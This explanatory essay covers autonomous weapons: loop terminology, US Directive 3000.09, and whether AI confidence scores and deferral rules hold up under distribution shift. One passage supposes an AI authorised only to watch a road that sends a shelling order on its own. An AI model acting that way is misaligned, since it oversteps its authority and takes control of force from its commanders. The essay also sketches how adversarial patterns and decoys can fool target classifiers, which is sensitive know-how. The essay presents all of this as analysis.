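# Can autonomous AI be trusted to judge its own risk, and should military robots always keep a human in the loop?

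## What do human in the loop, teleoperation and autonomy mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A few are in service, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and many more weapons automate part of an attack. The dispute is over who should judge danger when a machine can do serious harm. One side holds that software cannot reliably tell when it is wrong or facing a situation it cannot handle, so a human must authorise its most serious actions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to any system that picks its targets from sensor data instead of human inputs, in war or in policing. The other side replies that human supervisors also fail, that an enemy can jam a radio link, and that some attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve a response.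 DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, doubted in 2024 that a human could always be in the loop "for every autonomous decision".

On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, but this is not a count of casualties from weapons that selected their own targets. Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "drone", "robot" and "autonomous weapon" as the same thing.

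### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of steps, often called the kill chain, and a human or a machine can do each one. The steps are to detect an object, identify it, select it as the target, authorise force against it, fire, and assess the result. The table lists abort last for convenience, but the order to stop can come at any moment before impact. Each column shows a typical arrangement, and individual models vary.

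| Step | Hand-flown drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Loitering munition searching for a target type | Missile-defence battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot, on a video feed | Pilot, on a video feed | Onboard sensors | Radar |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software, by comparison with a stored type | Software, from speed and course |
| Select | Pilot | Pilot, by marking the target on a screen | Software | Software |
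| Authorise | Pilot or commander, for this target | Pilot or commander, for this target | Commander at launch, for an area and a type | Commander, on switching to automatic, for a class of threat |
| Fire | Pilot | Software steers the last stretch and detonates | Software | Software |
| Assess | Pilot, or the crew of a second drone | Crew of a second drone | Often nobody at the time | Radar and software, then the crew |
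| Abort | Pilot, while the link holds | Pilot, while the link holds | Operator, if the model has a link and it holds | Crew, by stopping further fire |

The first column covers teleoperation, in which a human steers the machine and fires any weapon over a data link. The second covers terminal guidance, in which software steers a munition over the last stretch to a target a human has already marked. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way, with operators flying the munition until its final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

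A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy has targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, so weapons in the third column predate the present wave of AI. Just Security reports that a more recent weapon, the Russian V2U, can use AI to find, choose and strike a target without radio contact. That account rests largely on Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious interest in the matter but also the best access to the wreckage.

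The "authorise" row matters most. A human appears in all four of its columns, so defenders of a weapon can nearly always say, truthfully, that a person approved its use. But in the first two columns the person approved an attack on a particular vehicle, while in the last two the person approved attacks on whatever the software later classifies as a vehicle of that kind, or as a missile.

### In, on and out of the loop

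"The loop" comes from control engineering. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 the weapons debate had settled on three terms, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set them out in a form that later writers still cite. Applied to the table, they come to this:

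- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot take the action until a human authorises that action. A person has approved this particular target.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Nobody has approved this particular target, but somebody in the "abort" row has the time and the means to intervene.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no human able to intervene in time.

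The hand-flown drone and the drone with terminal guidance both have a human in the loop. The loitering munition has a human on the loop if an operator can see what it is diving at and call it off. Otherwise, the human is out of the loop.

Missile defence is the standard example of a human on the loop, though an imperfect one. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, summarising work by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, describes weapons that must fire faster than a human can react, though the human can stop *future* firing. The crew therefore can't stop a mistaken first shot, but they can prevent further ones. Human Rights Watch addresses this problem by counting a weapon as "fully autonomous" whenever human supervision is too limited to matter, regardless of the weapon's official label.

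Moving from a human "in" the loop to a human "on" the loop is a change of one level on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later graded schemes descend from this scale. At the bottom, the human makes every decision, and at the top the computer decides, acts, and tells the human only if it is programmed to do so. At level five the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At level six it informs the human in time to stop it, and otherwise goes ahead. If the operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, but one with a human on the loop shoots. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same distinction, based on whether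 the machine stops and waits for a positive human action.

DiNapoli thinks the whole vocabulary should be dropped. His best argument is that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and deciding to switch the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises when a fighter pilot "calls plays" for uncrewed aircraft flying alongside and one of them attacks something. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would consider a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

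This objection is a better reason to specify which loop one means than to abandon the terms. If the loop is always the use of force against a particular target, most of the ambiguity disappears. A pilot who calls a play without approving the target is then not in the loop. DiNapoli's other objection, that the terms set no minimum standard for the human's part, is harder to answer. An operator who presses "approve" after half a second counts as in the loop just as much as one who has watched the building all morning. Some lawyers and campaigners therefore prefer a different standard, meaningful human control.

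### Why one weapon can change category

The three terms describe how a weapon is being controlled at a given moment, not its hardware. Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition and must approve each target it proposes, but a hill then cuts the link. If the munition is programmed to circle until contact returns, a human is still in the loop. If it is programmed to attack anything that matches the stored target type, the human is out of the loop, even though the airframe and flight are the same. A missile-defence crew makes a similar change by hand when it approves each launch against a lone aircraft, then switches to automatic because twenty missiles are approaching. These cases support Caton's recommendation, in a paper for the US Army War College, that policy treat autonomy as something that varies with context and mission.

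Real weapons show this. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator *on* the loop, and the drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which would put a human *in* the loop. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report, however, described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to any operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this. Just Security, which recounts both cases, concludes that what makes a weapon autonomous is partly the choice to let it act alone. That seems right, and it makes rules harder to verify, because the choice may be a software setting that an inspector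 could miss when examining the drone.

People also confuse autonomy in movement with autonomy in the decision to fire. A drone can take off, hold its course in wind, avoid trees and fly home by itself while a human makes every decision about force. A gun fixed to a ship's deck can choose what to shoot even though it cannot move around by itself. Horowitz (2016) noted that military robots already used autonomy widely in autopilots, target tracking, guidance and detonation, while only a small number of weapon systems had human-supervised autonomy. The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal, but operators had selected the targets on their screens.

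Teleoperation is therefore only one way to keep a human in the loop. A teleoperated weapon does nothing unless its operator makes it, but a weapon can also navigate, search and aim on its own and still need a person's approval to fire.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Much of the public debate uses definitions from US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. The term therefore covers both weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of it, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013)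 pointed out about the earlier version.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find the targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition to them, as long as the operator still decides which targets to attack. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a particular model of tank.

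Under that last rule, the drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, and the loitering munition that searches for a target type is autonomous. Three senior officials must approve the loitering munition before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption or an earlier approval covers it. The missile-defence battery is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, and the Directive exempts it from that senior review when it protects crewed ships, vehicles or bases against incoming objects. The hand-flown drone is mostly outside the Directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually but covers armed platforms under remote control. None of these labels makes a weapon illegal. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that the Directive bans no type of system and only determines which ones need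 extra scrutiny.

Critics say the Directive leaves borderline cases open, and on some of them they have a point. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Directive doesn't say whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The operator did select a specific group, but it has dispersed, and the software would have to decide which tanks had belonged to it. The article also criticizes the use of very broad classes such as "any armored vehicle", but the Directive is clearer on this point than the criticism suggests, because it expressly excludes general classes.

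Another gap in the Directive's wording is that it defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but which its owners intend to run only with human approval, arguably meets both definitions. The exemption from senior review also depends on intention, so such a drone could skip the review because its owners promise to use it that way. The Directive does forbid commanders to use an exempted weapon outside the exemption without fresh approval, but this helps only if they have time to seek it.

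### Risk, and two kinds of judgement

Risk, in its simplest form, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a munition misidentifies its target 2% of the time. If it mistakenly attacks a van with two people in it, the expected loss is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 lives per attack. If it mistakenly attacks a bus with forty people, the expected loss is 0.8 lives, twenty times greater, even though the software is equally accurate. Directive 3000.09 does not define risk, but it asks designers to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures, which means reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. A weapon that never fires would not satisfy the directive because it could not meet its mission. Holding fire can also kill people, for example when a battery lets a missile reach a crowded ship.

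International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, puts limits on an attack that no calculation of this kind can override. Three of its principles recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
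- **Precautions:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

To apply these principles, a human or a machine has to judge, for example, whether a person is a combatant and how many people are in a house. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots would fail at this, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions. The human or machine also has to judge how likely its answer is to be wrong and what would happen if it were, which for a machine is self-assessment.

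A system can be good at one of these two abilities and bad at the other, and an invented example shows how much the second matters. System A classifies 100 people and gets 5 wrong, with no sign of which 5. System B gets 20 wrong, but it flags 30 doubtful cases for a human, and all 20 errors are among them. If the human misjudges one in ten of the flagged cases, System B and its operator make 3 errors, compared with 5 for System A. System B is therefore the safer weapon despite being the weaker classifier, as long as its flags are reliable and someone is available to review them.

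Directive 3000.09 already assumes some ability of this kind. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. The weapon can check the time and area with a clock and a position fix. To check the other constraints, its software has to detect when its answers can no longer be trusted in the scene in front of it.

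## Can a machine tell how likely it is to be wrong?

Recognition software attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the simplest way for a weapon to limit its own mistakes is to not act when the score is low. This can work well in familiar conditions, often after one small correction, but in unfamiliar conditions the score tends to stay high even as the answers get worse.

### Where a confidence score comes from

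A neural network that sorts images into classes computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a network with three classes gives a vehicle a score of 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor". The powers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the network classifies the vehicle as a tank with a confidence of 148.4 ÷ 158.5, or about 0.94.

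This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.94 are right 94% of the time. To check, engineers have to collect many answers with a confidence near 0.94 and count how many were right. The arithmetic also has no option for "none of these". If the camera is pointed at a combine harvester, the three numbers still add up to 1, and "tank" may get most of that total.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

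P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 are right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

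ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For example, 1,000 answers might fall into two bins. The first has 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, but only 90% are right. The second has 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.70, and 70% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03, or 3%.

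Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and the error was mostly overconfidence. Their explanation is plausible. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, so training keeps raising its confidence.

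A system can have a low ECE and still be unsafe to leave alone. If it is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 for every case, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't distinguish the wrong cases from the right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about language models, and it also applies to System A in the invented example above, which made 5 errors in 100 with no sign of which 5. A useful score must also discriminate, giving wrong answers lower scores than right ones.

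Binning can hide the errors that matter most for a weapon. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal bins, so their top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose half the answers in that bin have a confidence of 0.995 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 98.5% of the time. The bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.9675, so it shows no calibration error. But a weapon that fires only when its confidence is above 0.99 would be wrong in one attack out of twenty.

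### When should the machine hand the decision over?

Deferral is a system's choice to hand a case to a human instead of acting. Let p be the probability that the system has identified its target correctly. If it acts alone, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful attack. It should therefore act alone only if

(1 − p) × cost of a wrongful attack < cost of deferring

The harm from deferring includes the delay, the chance that the target escapes, and any mistakes by the human who receives the case. If a wrongful attack is 100 times as harmful as deferring, the chance that the attack is wrongful, 1 − p, must be below 0.01, so p must exceed 0.99. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 0.999. Somebody has to choose the ratio, because calibration cannot determine it.

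The rule depends on an accurate value of p. Suppose the system reports 0.995 but is right only 95% of the time in cases like this one. If deferring counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful attack as 100, the system calculates an expected loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units and attacks. The true expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, five times the loss from deferring. Over 1,000 such decisions, its commander would expect 5 wrongful attacks but get 50.

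At this threshold, an error of 4.5 percentage points reverses the decision, though it would look respectable in most published tests. Checking that a system is right more than 99% of the time also takes a lot of work. Even if the system makes no mistakes, testers need about 300 independent trials to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, and they must repeat those trials for each kind of terrain, weather and target the claim is supposed to cover.

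Under this rule, a weapon may attack on weaker evidence when its radio link is jammed. Jamming makes it more likely that the target will be gone before a human answers, which raises the expected harm of deferring and lowers the threshold for attacking. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a limit from outside the calculation, such as the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

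### The same detector in a different village

A confidence score can become wrong even if the detector works as well as before. A detector might flag 95% of combatants and wrongly flag 2% of civilians. In an area of 50,000 people where 1 in 50 is a combatant, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 combatants and 980 of the 49,000 civilians, so about 49% of its alarms would be right.

In another area of the same size, only 1 person in 500 is a combatant. The detector flags 95 of the 100 combatants and 998 of the 49,900 civilians, so about 9% of its alarms are right. The detector and both its error rates are the same in the two areas, and only the share of combatants differs.

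Suppose engineers set the detector's confidence scores on a test range where half the people played combatants. An alarm there would be right about 98% of the time, so the engineers could honestly give it a score of 0.98. The true probability is half that in the first area and less than a tenth in the second. An alarm alone would meet a threshold of 0.99 only if more than two thirds of the people in view were combatants.

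The correction is easy if someone knows the new mix. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5, whatever the odds were before. But people seldom know the share of combatants on a particular street, and it can change within the hour. This weakens any claim that a weapon is "99% accurate", because accuracy on a test set depends on that set's mix.

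### Correcting the scores, and what happens in bad weather

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the tank example, a temperature of 2 turns the raw scores into 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The answer remains "tank", since dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. The engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training.

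Guo and colleagues report that this adjustment cut the ECE of one network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. This is the best case for machine self-assessment. A single number can correct most of the overconfidence if, as Guo and colleagues specify, the training, held-back and test images all come from the same distribution.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it now operates in. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured its effect by distorting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They compared temperature scaling with several alternatives, including ensembles, which average the answers of networks trained separately from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about an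 image, the average confidence drops. The table gives the ECE for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
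| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best on these images. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger group, but they need about five times the computing power of one, which is a burden on a small drone. An error of 5.3% is still larger than the gap that reversed the decision in the example above.

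In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, which are closer to battlefield conditions than distorted holiday photographs are. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clear images in four classification tests, the networks were right 84% of the time on average, and their confidence matched their accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the heaviest. A human analyst might also do badly on those pictures, but a useful confidence score would have fallen along with accuracy, and the networks' confidence did not fall nearly enough.

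The eight networks trained on overhead imagery were more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs. At the middle level of cloud, their ECE was 0.400, and 0.403 after temperature scaling. The ECE of the networks trained on ordinary photographs was 0.241, and scaling didn't improve that either. The difference is worrying because an army would probably buy networks with specialist training. But the two groups also differed in size and design, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the training caused the difference.

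Lehmann and colleagues then tested deferral, the remedy that matters most here. They set aside the 10% of pictures on which each network was least confident, as if handing them to a person, and measured accuracy on the rest. This improved accuracy on clear pictures. As the distortion grew, the benefit shrank to nothing, and for a few networks it turned slightly negative, because the errors were no longer among the low-confidence cases. System B in the earlier example was safe only because it flagged all its errors, and cloud is enough to make it miss some.

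These numbers may not hold for every system. The cloud was synthetic, and the researchers trained only a small final layer, leaving the rest of each network unchanged. Their ensembles were five such layers sharing one network, a weaker version of the separately trained networks that Ovadia and colleagues used. A fully retrained system might do better, but manufacturers' papers won't show whether it does. Lehmann and colleagues looked at 152 papers presenting networks for satellite imagery and found none that reported a calibration measure.

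Some newer results are much better. *M-PFT* (2026) tests vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, on four kinds of changed image, including black-and-white sketches and artistic renderings. Their average ECE was 3.92% without any adjustment, and the paper's training method reduced it to 2.03%. *TrustMix* (2026) presents a correction that engineers fit using only familiar images. On the heaviest distortions of three standard image sets, it had or tied for the lowest ECE of the methods compared. Poor calibration under shift can therefore be avoided, at least in some cases. Broad training seems to help, and a sketch of a dog is presumably less unfamiliar to a model trained on millions of captioned pictures than cloud is to a network trained only on clear ones. But no one can predict the result for a new condition from the results for old ones. In the overhead-imagery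 tests, the ranking of networks by calibration on clear pictures had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud.

### Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

Engineers can add a separate check on whether the input resembles anything in the training data, instead of correcting the confidence score. If it doesn't, the weapon defers, however high its confidence. Without such a check, a network can give confident answers about inputs unlike any it was trained on. When Ovadia and colleagues took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on images that contained no digits, most methods still gave confident answers. In another test, they trained networks to tell 10 groups of bacteria apart by their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other groups. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

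Most detectors of this kind use the internal values that a network computes for an image before its final layer picks a class. They treat these values as coordinates and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest training images, or from the centre of each class. Lehmann and colleagues consider this more promising than confidence, and mention TARDIS, a detector that uses internal values to spot unfamiliar satellite images. They leave open whether such signals lead to better-calibrated answers. Their own measurements give a reason for doubt. In the networks trained on overhead imagery, cloud cover shifted the internal values rather little, even though these networks lost as much accuracy as the others. A detector that measures this shift would therefore have a weaker signal in those networks.

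A robot can also work safely in unfamiliar conditions. A drone trained in summer, for example, may still recognise a tank in snow. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that stops a robot only if two warnings coincide, one for an unfamiliar scene and another for high uncertainty in the movements the software generates. This reduces needless stops, but a robot that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene will trigger only the first warning and will not stop.

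Designers of household and factory robots mainly want to avoid false alarms, because people won't use a robot that keeps stopping. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) both give a mathematical upper limit on how often the warning goes off during a successful run in familiar conditions. Neither guarantees that the warning will catch failures, and *Deployment-Time Reliability* explains that no such guarantee is possible without examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. For a weapon, missed warnings matter more than false alarms. If a wrongful attack is 100 times as bad as a pause, the limit should be on missed warnings, but nobody has a representative set of examples of how the software will fail on a future battlefield.

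### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even if the confidence scores are poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their scenarios, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps, adds the option "not listed here", and gives each a confidence. In its basic form, the method then goes as follows:

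1. Engineers collect practice scenarios, say 400, and record the right option in each.
2. For every scenario they calculate 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model nearly missed it.
3. They choose a tolerable failure rate, say 15%, and sort the 400 scores from low to high. They take the score at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st, and call it q.
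4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The guarantee holds if the new scenario is the same kind as the 400 practice ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is among those the robot keeps. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly so that one set of practice scenarios can be reused for many new ones. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole sequence by its weakest step.

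The method worked as promised in the laboratory. A robot arm sorting toy food had a target of choosing the right plan 75% of the time, and it did so in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked often, in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. When the researchers switched to a language model that was biased towards certain answer letters, the robot still met its target in a kitchen task, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. This is attractive because a worse model leads to more questions rather than more errors. However, the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time.

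The proof also makes the large assumption that the human supervisor always gives the right answer. And it requires the 401 scenarios to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them, nothing about them would show which was the new one. Combat continually breaks this second assumption, because the enemy changes vehicles and habits, buildings collapse, lenses get dirty, and each attack alters the scene of the next. Once the new scenario comes from different conditions than the others, its score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the proof no longer supports the 85% figure.

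Even if exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across cases. Suppose 80% of a weapon's cases are vehicles on open roads, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 20% are vehicles in crowded streets, where it succeeds 45% of the time. The overall success rate is 85%, which meets the guarantee. Very high targets also need more data. For 99%, the threshold is the 397th of 400 scores, so it depends on a handful of the hardest cases. For 99.9%, the formula requires a 401st score, which doesn't exist, so the robot must keep every option and always ask.

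Later work extends the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that these models' confidence is miscalibrated and offers two lightweight remedies, one of which averages the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. *CalVLA* (2026) attributes the problem to the models learning by imitating demonstrations, which doesn't teach them whether a movement will succeed. A robot whose gripper misses an object can carry on with full confidence, as though holding it. *CalVLA* trains the model to give lower confidence to attempts that end in failure. This makes confidence better at ranking attempts by their chance of success but, according to the paper, does not make the numbers true probabilities.

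*INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal prediction with a trained network that decides when a robot needs help, and tests both with objects the robot had not seen and positions it had not practised. The paper treats the conformal guarantee as formally valid only in the familiar setting. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses the other weakness, unnecessary questions. If the model's scores are poor, too many options pass the threshold and the robot asks for help it doesn't need, so the method reshapes the scores before applying the threshold. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks, because an uncertain movement early on can ruin the rest of the task. These are real improvements for a warehouse, where the owner can collect new practice cases every week. An army can also collect new cases between operations,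 but its guarantee will always be for the previous conditions.

### An enemy looks for the mistakes

Calibration describes a network's average performance over some range of cases, but an enemy, unlike the weather, can search for the network's weak points and choose which cases turn up. Suppose that 1 paint scheme in 1,000 makes a network classify a tank as a tractor with a confidence above 0.99. If armies painted their tanks at random, the mistake would occur once in a thousand encounters and would barely affect the results of a calibration test. An enemy who discovers that scheme will use it on every tank, raising the error rate for those tanks from 0.1% to 100%.

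Armies have always hidden equipment and built decoys to fool human eyes, but software can be fooled in new ways. Researchers have known for more than a decade that someone with access to a network can calculate small changes to an image that make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence, even when a person sees no important difference. This is harder to do outdoors, where paint or printed patterns must work from many angles, than on a computer file. But an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition can test as many patterns as it likes in private, and a pattern that works will work against every munition with the same software. An ensemble offers less protection against this than against bad weather, because a pattern that fools one network often fools others trained on similar data. If the munition also has a detector of unfamiliar scenes, the enemy can test patterns against that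 too.

An enemy can also use deception to exploit the deferral rule. Even if it can't trick the weapon into a confident mistake, it may be able to keep the weapon's confidence low by half-covering vehicles or filling a street with objects that look roughly like launchers. The weapon then refers every doubtful case to an operator, who may be overwhelmed or cut off. Fighters can also make the weapon's assumed base rate wrong by taking off their uniforms and moving in among civilians, which changes the mix of people without altering the detector.

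None of the calibration figures above measures any of this. The blur, noise and cloud in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues and by Lehmann and colleagues were random. One of the four image sets in *M-PFT* is called "natural adversarial examples", but it consists of unaltered photographs that happen to be difficult for networks. The published numbers are therefore optimistic for any weapon whose targets know it is coming. Guo and colleagues mention work by Volodymyr Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon on keeping confidence calibrated even if an adversary picks the inputs. That method requires the right answer after each prediction, which a munition doesn't provide when it destroys itself and its target.

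### What language models report about their own confidence

A user can also ask a language model for an answer and a percentage expressing its confidence in that answer. The model generates both as text, and this percentage is a different quantity from the softmax figure. Planning and advisory systems built on language models may pass such percentages on to commanders.

The best current results are good. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models were graded by Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong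 one. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises a model that gives the same safe number for every question. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. One volunteer is a weak baseline, but the result shows that software can sometimes assess its own answers as well as a person can. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was among the newest in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. Within each family, larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

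That last point is a problem for weapons, because a drone that has lost its link can use only the computer it carries. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether their answers are right or wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to the operator would then send many easy cases and hold back the hard ones. The wording of the request also changes the confidence a model reports, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier evaluations.

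Models' poor self-assessment seems to come partly from how they report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal values of several models and found a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right. The percentage the models stated depended on a different, almost unrelated pattern of values. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal substantially reduced the calibration error. A developer with full access to a model can therefore get a better estimate of its reliability than a user can by asking it, though a signal learned from exam questions may be less reliable on other tasks.

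All these tests measure how well a model can judge whether its answer to a question is correct. A system that can act also needs to judge how much harm an action would do and whether anyone has authorised it. A model may be well calibrated about its answers but bad at judging its actions.

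## How do general-purpose AI systems judge danger and the limits of their authority?

Judging danger takes at least three abilities: forecasting what will happen, choosing a proportionate response, and recognising when one's own action is dangerous or unauthorised. A system can have one of these without the others. Suppose a commander authorises an AI system only to watch a road. The system might correctly give a 70% chance that a convoy will attack a base that night, but then recommend a disproportionate response, such as shelling the town the convoy is passing through, and send the order to the guns without permission.

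Most of the evidence comes from language models and from agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools. A small munition probably doesn't run a language model, but the planning software that supports it might.

### Forecasting events

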